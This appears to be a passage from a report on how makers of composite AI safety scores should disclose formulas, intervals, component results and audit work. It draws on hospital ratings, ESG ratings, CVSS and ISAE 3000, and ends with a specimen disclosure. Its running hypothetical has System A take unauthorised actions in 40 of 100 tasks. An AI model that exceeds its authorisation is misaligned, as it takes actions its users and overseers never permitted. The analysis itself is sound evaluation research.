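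Adding words to numbers seems to help readers more than replacing the numbers with words. Medical Xpress (2009) reports an experiment in which 54% of people chose a higher-quality health plan when its figures came with labels such as "good" and "fair", compared with 39% of those who saw the figures alone. Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins (2014), in *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act*, add that people who saw such labels still considered the numbers. But a label makes people give more weight to whatever it describes. If a maker labels a score of 0.81 "fit for deployment" without good evidence for the cut-off, the label will probably make decisions worse.

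The wording of a component result can matter as much as the result. Peters describes a study in which experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. A maker that described A's unauthorised actions as "40 out of every 100" and B's as "14%" could therefore exaggerate the gap between them without printing a false number.

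### Hospital stars and a weight that moved

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the American agency that runs Medicare, began giving hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars in 2016. It sorted about 60 measures into seven groups. Mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience each had a weight of 22%, and three smaller groups had 4% each. CMS chose these group weights, but it used a latent variable model to estimate the weights within each group. In this model, one hidden level of quality causes all the results in a group. The estimates were based on how the measures varied together, so the weights could change whenever new data arrived.

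The dominant measure in the safety group had been PSI-90, a composite of several kinds of patient-safety event. In the ratings that CMS prepared for July 2018, complications after hip and knee replacements became dominant instead. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned from its preview that it would drop from five stars to three.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a hospital scores 90 on one safety measure and 50 on another. If the measures have weights of 90% and 10% within the safety group, the hospital's safety score is 86. If the weights are swapped, the score falls to 54, although nothing has changed at the hospital. If the safety group makes up 22% of the overall score, the overall score drops by about 7 points.

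The latent variable model was also a doubtful choice because it assumes that the measures all reflect one underlying level of safety, although surgical complications and infections need not rise and fall together. The measure that agrees best with the others in the model is not necessarily the most important for patients.

Outsiders could trace the problem because CMS published its method, its code and the hospitals' results on each measure. Rush's analysts worked out why the rating had fallen and objected, and CMS postponed the July release. It published new ratings in February 2019, still using the latent variable model. Since 2021 it has instead used a simple average of the measures within each group. It also merged some of the smaller groups and began comparing hospitals with others that report a similar number of groups.

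This is good evidence that disclosure can lead experts to correct a score, but it does not show that patients understood the stars better or chose better hospitals. *Wisdom of the Experts Versus Opinions of the Crowd* notes that critics of the revised method still object to its relative grading, its lack of true comparisons between similar hospitals and its inadequate checks on the data.

### Why company ratings disagree

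Investors buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which grade companies' conduct, as the AI Safety Index does. Different raters often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found that correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

To find out why, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and estimated the weight each rater gave to each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts.

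| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters assess the same category differently | 56% |
| Scope | Raters include different categories | 38% |
| Weight | Raters give the same category different importance | 6% |

Two raters of AI companies could disagree because they measure whistleblower protection differently, one by reading the companies' policies and the other by counting reported cases of retaliation. To understand why the grades differ, readers would need the separate results and a description of how each rater obtained them. Knowing that both raters give the category a weight of 10% would not explain the difference.

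The 6% applies only to these raters, and the swap between A and B shows that weights can matter. But the figure suggests that publishing the weights alone may explain little of the disagreement between ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that a rater who gave a company good marks in one category tended to give it good marks in others. The same halo effect could influence any AI panel whose experts grade a company in several domains. Publishing the individual grades would help outsiders check for it.

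The European Union responded to concerns about environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings with Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since 2 July 2026. Raters that operate in the EU must publish an overview of their methods, data sources and main assumptions. They must state whether a rating concerns financial risks to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. If they combine the three parts into one rating, they must publish the weight of each. Subscribers and the rated companies receive more detailed information than the public does.

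The regulation does not require raters to agree, and it bars public authorities from interfering with their methods. Raters can therefore still measure different things, but the regulation should make differences in scope and weight easier to see. It may do less to reveal differences in measurement, the largest source of disagreement, because the public will not necessarily get the results for each indicator. It is too early to tell whether the rules will improve investors' decisions.

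### A score that carries its components

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association known as FIRST, maintains it and asks anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector string as well. The string is a short code that records the version of the system and the value of each component. For example:

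`CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`

This describes a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over a network, without an account or any help from a user. The last three entries give the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Here the attacker can read secret data (C:H) but cannot change data or shut the system down.

For a flaw of this kind, version 3.1 computes the score as:

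3.89 + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

A high effect counts as 0.56, a low one as 0.22 and none as 0. The result for this flaw, which leaks data, is 7.48, and the scoring system rounds it up to 7.5. A flaw that only lets an attacker shut a system down also scores 7.5. A clinic that stores medical records may care more about the leak, while a public weather service may care more about the shutdown. Users can tell the two flaws apart by reading the string, even though the scores are the same.

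The version label is just as useful. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014, scores 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3.1 because the formula and definitions changed. Without the label, a reader could mistake the difference for a disagreement about how dangerous Heartbleed was.

Anyone can recompute 7.5 from the string, but this confirms only the arithmetic, not that the formula is sound. *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2018) criticises the system for turning ordered categories into numbers without adequate justification. It also objects that many organisations treat the score as a measure of risk, although the base score does not account for how likely an attack is or how much a particular organisation depends on the software.

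Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, replaced the formula. Experts compared groups of similar vectors by severity, and the system now looks up a flaw's group and adjusts the score within it. New labels show whether a score covers only the basic properties of a flaw or also current threats and the user's own environment. These changes address some of the criticism, but a single number still combines different kinds of harm.

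The string also does not reveal errors in the component values. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they evaluated some components of common flaws inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Comparing the two strings would help an expert find which component had changed, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a problem.

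An AI score could easily carry a similar string. System A's might read "87, version 2.1, refusal 98, consistency 96, robustness 94, authorised actions 60". Most readers could notice the 60 without looking up the formula. The string would still need a link to the error rates and intervals because, as CVSS shows, doubtful component values can look exact.

### Transfer to AI scores

None of the reader experiments described here used an AI rating. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* comes closer, because its participants judged the confidence of human and artificial agents. But they watched the agents perform a task, which is very different from reading a published score.

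The findings about misunderstanding probably transfer best to AI scores, because the researchers who misread error bars were used to statistics, and error bars on an AI score are no easier to interpret. The evidence that disclosure fixes misunderstanding is weaker. People recognized that a range meant uncertainty but barely responded to its width, and an extra caption only partly corrected their beliefs about the boulder.

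Evidence on decisions is harder to apply to AI systems. In the hospital and boulder experiments, the researchers could define a best answer, and the participants faced no real consequences. A company that buys an AI system has its own priorities, more time and perhaps technical staff, so it might make better use of component results. It might also set a minimum composite score in its purchasing rules and ignore everything else. An experiment could test this by asking procurement staff to choose between systems like A and B, with some seeing only the composite scores and others also seeing intervals or components. It would need to measure whether their choices fit requirements they had written down beforehand, because greater trust or satisfaction would not show that they had chosen well.

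Correction by experts requires the least from ordinary readers, but someone must have both the data and a reason to check it. Rush had a strong reason because it was about to lose two stars. A hospital that had gained two stars from the same change would have had little incentive to complain. AI developers have the same incentives, so a score maker that relies on them to check its scores will mostly hear about errors that make their systems look worse. Errors that make a system look better are more dangerous for its users, and finding them requires giving researchers with no stake in the result access to the data.

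## Assurance reports: what must accompany a score that supports a claim

Auditors have long had rules for checking a claim on behalf of people who cannot check it themselves. The main international standard for claims outside financial statements is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2013. It isn't specific to AI, but anyone applying it to a composite score would have to state exactly what the check confirmed.

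### The parts of an assurance engagement

Suppose the developer of System A wants to show buyers its score of 87 and pays an audit firm to check it.

| Part | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the thing measured | A's developer |
| Measurer | Whoever measures it | The tester who produced the score |
| Practitioner | The independent professional who checks the result | The audit firm |
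| Intended users | The people who will rely on the report | Buyers |
| Subject matter | The thing measured, and the resulting information | A's behaviour in the tests, and the score of 87 |
| Criteria | The rules for measuring it | The published test procedure and formula |
| Evidence | What the practitioner examines | Stored responses, verdicts, human labels and code |
| Conclusion | The practitioner's written finding | Whether the 87 follows from the criteria |

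The criteria must be suitable, which ISAE 3000 defines as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A published formula does well on reliability, because two people applying it to the same verdicts get the same number. Completeness is harder to achieve, because criteria are incomplete if they omit something that could reasonably affect users' decisions, and A's four components omit privacy. A careful practitioner might therefore refuse to report on a "safety score" but agree to report on a "score for refusals, consistency, robustness and authorised actions".

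Intended users must also be able to see the criteria. A maker that keeps its scoring formula secret could hire someone to check the arithmetic but could not publish the result as an ISAE 3000 report for buyers.

The practitioner can confirm that A scored 87 under the procedure by recalculating the mean, matching the files to the version record and rechecking some of the judge's verdicts. If these checks find no errors, the score is confirmed, even though A took unauthorised actions in 40 of 100 cases. To conclude that A is safe enough to connect to a payment account, the practitioner would need evidence from that setting and different criteria, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised payments.

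Loose wording can blur the two claims. DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a template for such reports, offers an opinion on whether the processes behind an AI system comply with "responsible AI standards, and best practices" and whether its outputs fit its intended goals. It usefully calls for the date of the review, the people interviewed and the documents examined. But two practitioners could read "best practices" differently, so the report would also need to name the standards and describe how the practitioner tested for compliance.

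### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the score complies with the criteria in all material respects." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the score fails to comply. The standard does not attach a percentage to either level.

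The amount of checking matters more when scores are close. Suppose people recheck a random sample of 55 of the judge's 400 verdicts on A and find no mistakes. The practitioner could then be 95% confident that fewer than 20 of the 400 are wrong. But 20 mistakes in A's favour would add five points to its score, five times its lead over B. Four mistakes would be enough to account for the lead, and to rule them out with the same confidence, the practitioner would need to recheck 211 verdicts. A report should therefore state how many verdicts were rechecked and how large an error would have counted as material.

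Under audit laws, too, a correct calculation doesn't always mean that a system is acceptable. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. The city's rules require auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of another, the first group's ratio is 0.60. Employers must publish the ratios and selection rates, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an auditor can correctly complete the audit of a tool that few people would call fair.

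Other laws govern a company's conduct. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly independent audits that give reasonable assurance of their compliance. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Complying with either law does not certify a composite score, and a developer should not imply that it does.

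### Confidence numbers in safety arguments

A claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Some engineers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the argument's conclusion. That calculation produces another composite score, which can be even harder to check.

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, and an expert is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If at most one claim can be false at a time, the chance is 50%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all true or all false, it is 95%. The same expert opinions can therefore support any figure from 50% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related, which people rarely know.

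In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined 12 proposed methods. Most used either Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one claim depends on others, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines degrees of belief from separate pieces of evidence. The proposers had mostly supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with experiments or records of past projects. Graydon and Holloway changed such examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

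Two simplified examples show how a combined score can overstate confidence. Suppose a safety case covers twenty hazards, with confidence of 0.99 for nineteen and zero for the last, which nobody has analysed. The average is 0.94, even though the system may have an uncontrolled hazard. Or suppose two test reports each support a claim with a belief of 0.8. Dempster's rule combines them into 0.96, which is reasonable if the reports are independent. If the second merely repeats data from the first, the belief should stay at 0.8.

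One reply is that reviewers rely on these methods for too much. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) proposes that reviewers estimate probabilities only after checking that the argument is logically sound and that every doubt raised has been answered. A reviewer who did this would reject the case with the unanalysed hazard before calculating anything. This answers the first example well, but it helps less with the second, because reviewers may not notice that two reports share data.

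Graydon and Holloway reasonably concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. A counterexample shows only that a method can fail, and unaided judgement fails too, but the proposers should provide that validation because they are asking people to rely on the number.

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried Assurance 2.0 on an argument that a frontier AI model could not give meaningful help with cyberattacks. They report that putting numbers on confidence was difficult, but that trying to do so helped improve the argument. They also propose having language models act as a panel of experts who make estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since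 the models could share a mistake, as automated judges do.

System A's score of 87 is the share of tests it passed and doesn't measure how likely A is to be safe. A safety case could cite A's score of 60 on authorised actions as evidence about one hazard, which would be much more useful than citing the 87.

### What guidance for AI evaluators asks for

The American standards agency NIST has drafted guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft, open for comment until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cites the draft in its own later guidance. AI 800-2 is voluntary, so following it does not mean an evaluator has passed an audit.

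Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. It also advises them to document their test settings and consider publishing item-level results alongside the totals. The draft addresses benchmark testing and does not explain how to apply this advice to a score that combines several benchmarks.

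Other documents give more detail on some of the disclosures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) comes from the team behind the agent reliability score. Canada's industry department, ISED, wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for the international network.

| Disclosure | International network | ISED | Princeton's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
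| Formula | The metric, and how it combines repeated attempts | The equation or code, and the reasons for choosing it | No specific request |
| Version identifiers | Numbered versions of the test, exact code, model and provider | Model version and settings, judge's version and prompt | Supports the draft's request for test settings |
| Calibration sample | Human judgements on a representative sample | How far people checked automated verdicts | Checks for errors in the benchmark's own grading |
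| Uncertainty interval | Standard errors or intervals | Intervals for almost all evaluations | Variation between runs of each task |
| Component-level results | Separate measurement of sub-components | No specific request | A score for each dimension, and the severity of failures |

None of the three explains how to choose weights for a composite score or how to test its ranking under other formulas. Princeton's comment reports that an overall reliability score has improved only marginally, but does not recommend what the maker of such a score should disclose. NIST has its own composite project, CoRIx, which combines measurements in a tree. NIST's 2025 report on a pilot lists the weighting of indicators and the treatment of uncertainty as future work.

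The advice on repeated attempts matters more than it may seem. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a task on each of five independent attempts.

| What counts as the result | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the attempts | 60% |
| Success in at least three | 68% |
| Success in at least one | 99% |
| Success in all five | 8% |

Any of these could reasonably be reported as "task success", depending on whether the user can try again, so a composite formula that lists only "task success, 25%" is incomplete.

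The international network's guidance, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also covers less than its title might suggest. It leaves out tests of safeguards (including automated refusal tests) and tests of how models tend to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, though many of its practices still apply to agents. Most of what System A's score measures falls into these areas. The guidance also leaves out the interpretation of results, so it doesn't advise makers on what a score of 87 means.

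Its numbering scheme also needs to change for composite scores. The first number of a version currently changes when the test's design changes significantly, the second after smaller adjustments and the third after bug fixes. The maker of a composite score should change the first number whenever old and new scores are no longer comparable, however small the change to the code. A bug fix in the scoring code could raise A's result on authorised actions from 60 to 70 and its composite score by 2.5 points, yet change only the third number under the current scheme.

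ISED illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, extending further below 83% than above it because a score cannot exceed 100%. ISED adds that a model with 87 correct answers might not really be better, because the intervals overlap. That conclusion is right, although overlap is a poor test in general. Even if the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly plus four more, an exact test shows that equally good models would differ by that much about 12.5% of the time.

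The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. As the network notes, Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the measurement is sound, so a tester would normally need evidence about the judge's errors. Results can hardly be reproduced without version identifiers and the scoring method. External validity means results carry over to real use, which none of the five disclosures can establish. The three requirements cover the evaluations but not how to combine their results.

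Civil rights groups want more detail for high-stakes uses. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations ask for results broken down by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics. When the alliance tested whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas by race, people who checked the raw data found faulty prompts and invented content that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also asks evaluators to plan for replacing judge models, because providers can withdraw them.

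NIST continues to publish drafts on other kinds of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a method for building customised assessments from several tests. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February, gives guidance on evaluating how much AI systems improve what people can do.

### The case for withholding

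A test maker who published everything would soon damage the test, because developers could train on its cases, even by accident if their software collects text from the web.

Some testers avoid this by keeping the cases private. Scale AI and NIST's AI centre developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both good and harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive said the data had to stay hidden because models overfit to widely distributed tests. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST has also set up a service that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see.

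When test cases are secret, outsiders cannot find the faulty ones. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident. After the researchers restricted the test to tasks without known grading errors, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. An independent reviewer therefore needs to inspect the cases, even if the public cannot.

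A tester can also publish some cases and hide the rest, as ISED suggests. If the split is random, a system that has not trained on the public cases should do about equally well on both parts. Suppose a system passes 95% of 500 public cases and 85% of 500 hidden ones. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 50 hidden cases, the margin would be about 10.1 points and the result would be inconclusive. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion, partly because developers can use public cases to generate similar training data.

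Makers may also want to hide the formula so that developers cannot work towards it. This worry is reasonable, because if A's developer knew that robustness counted for a quarter of the score, it could gain a point by training the system on reworded instructions, without addressing its unauthorised actions. But secrecy offers little protection if the maker uses a weighted mean and publishes component results. The four weights add up to 100%, so knowing three gives the fourth, and the overall and component scores of three sufficiently different systems would usually reveal them all, apart from rounding. Hiding the component results as well would prevent this, but would also hide A's 60 from buyers.

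It is better to publish the formula and make it less rewarding to game. The score's maker can replace the hidden cases regularly, set minimum results for critical components and avoid sharp thresholds. Some effort to raise the score is desirable. For example, users would benefit if A's developer reduced unauthorised actions because the formula weighted them more heavily.

Hazardous content is the clearest reason to withhold test material. A test about weapons may contain accurate instructions, and a record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would help people repeat them. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they built and validated such a dataset and, where safe, to provide invented examples. A maker can also publish the number of cases, the judge's error rates and the overall results without revealing any instructions.

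Component results are less clear-cut. A low score on a particular kind of attack can help attackers find a weakness, but users also need it to know what to protect themselves from. A short delay while the developer fixes the fault seems reasonable, as security researchers often give companies time to fix a flaw before announcing it. Withholding the result indefinitely would leave buyers exposed to a weakness that attackers could find for themselves. The general statement that A takes unauthorised actions is of little help to an attacker, so A's maker should publish it at once.

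### Tiered disclosure and independent inspection

ISED separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments or oversight organisations, and the developers of the tested systems. Its tiers could apply to the five disclosures as follows.

| Disclosure | Public | Independent inspector | Developer of the tested system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | All of it | All of it, with the working code | All of it |
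| Version identifiers | Labels, dates and checksums | The files behind the checksums | The settings used for its system |
| Calibration sample | Labelling policy, counts and error rates | The labelled responses | Verdicts that it disputes |
| Uncertainty interval | The interval and what it covers | Case-by-case results, to recalculate it | The interval and what it covers |
| Component-level results | A result for each component | Every case, including hazardous ones | Enough failures to find the cause |

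The European Code has a similar arrangement. Companies that sign it send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

An inspector can answer many of the objections to secrecy by confirming that the test cases exist, that they cover what the developer claims, and that the score follows from the results. The public then has to trust the inspector, so the report should state who chose and paid the inspector, what the inspector could not see, and whether the inspector could publish an unfavourable finding without the developer's permission. An inspection is much weaker evidence if the developer can quietly replace the inspector after a bad result.

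Developers need enough detail to fix faults, but may simply train on any failed cases they receive. The tester should therefore keep other cases of the same kind and use them to check the fix.

Inspection also costs money, which could exclude small research teams. These teams could publish their work as unaudited, and the amount of checking could increase with the consequences of relying on the score. A research ranking might need only public code and results, while a score that a hospital uses to approve a system should have an independent check.

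### A specimen disclosure for System A

The following page applies these ideas to System A. Details not in the running example, including the severities and the judge's error counts, are invented.

| Line | What the maker publishes | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | System A, build 4.2, scored 87 out of 100 under procedure 2.1.0. | It ties the number to one system and one procedure. |
| Main weakness | A took unauthorised actions in 40 of 100 tasks: 31 of low severity, 7 medium and 2 high. | The average hides this result, and many buyers need it first. |
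| Components, with 95% intervals | Refusals 98 (93–99), consistency 96 (90–98), robustness 94 (88–97), authorised actions 60 (50–69). Each has 100 cases. | Buyers can apply their own priorities. |
| Interval for the score | 84 to 90, at 95% confidence. It covers the choice of cases, variation between runs and the judge's measured errors. | Readers can see how precise the score is and which errors the range includes. |
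| Formula | Mean of the four pass rates with equal weights and no rescaling, rounded to a whole number. | Anyone can recalculate the 87. |
| Other formulas | Geometric mean 85, minimum 60. | Readers can see how much depends on the choice of average. |
| Comparison | A's lead of 1 point over System B has a margin of 4.5 points. The test does not establish which scores higher. B leads if authorised actions have a weight of 28% or more. | It prevents readers from treating a small gap as a ranking. |
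| Judge | Two people labelled 50 random responses per component. The judge caught 24 of 26 failures and wrongly failed 2 of 174 passes. | It shows both kinds of error and how much evidence supports them. |
| Version record | Link to the exact settings, tools, judge, test software and dates, with checksums for the test cases and judge's prompt. | It allows later comparisons and reveals changes. |
| Withheld material | The test cases and harmful responses. The inspector had access to both. | Readers know what they cannot check themselves. |
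| Interests | A's developer paid for the test and the inspection. | Readers can consider possible bias. |
| Independent check | Limited assurance. The inspector recalculated the score, rechecked 55 verdicts and found nothing to suggest that it departs from procedure 2.1.0. | It states the work done and confirms the calculation, not A's safety. |
| Expiry | When A, its tools, the judge or the judge's prompt changes, and after 90 days at the latest. | Old evidence may not describe the current product. |
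| Not claimed | That A is safe for any particular use, protects privacy, behaves the same outside the tests or is better than B. | It names conclusions that readers might otherwise draw. |

The judge missed two failures and raised two false alarms, so its mistakes cancel out in the sample and the score stays at 87. They still add uncertainty, because people labelled only half of the 400 responses. Allowing for this widens the margin from about 2.9 points to 3.2, but the rounded interval stays the same. The judge caught 24 of 26 failures, but the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 76% to 98%.

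For a chart or an advertisement, a maker could shorten the page to one line with the score, its interval and the main weakness, such as "87 (84–90), unauthorised actions in 40 of 100 tasks", and link to everything else. The disclaimer at the bottom of the page would be a poor substitute, because a buyer could read that A is not certified as safe for any particular use without learning that it exceeded its authorisation in 40 of 100 tasks.
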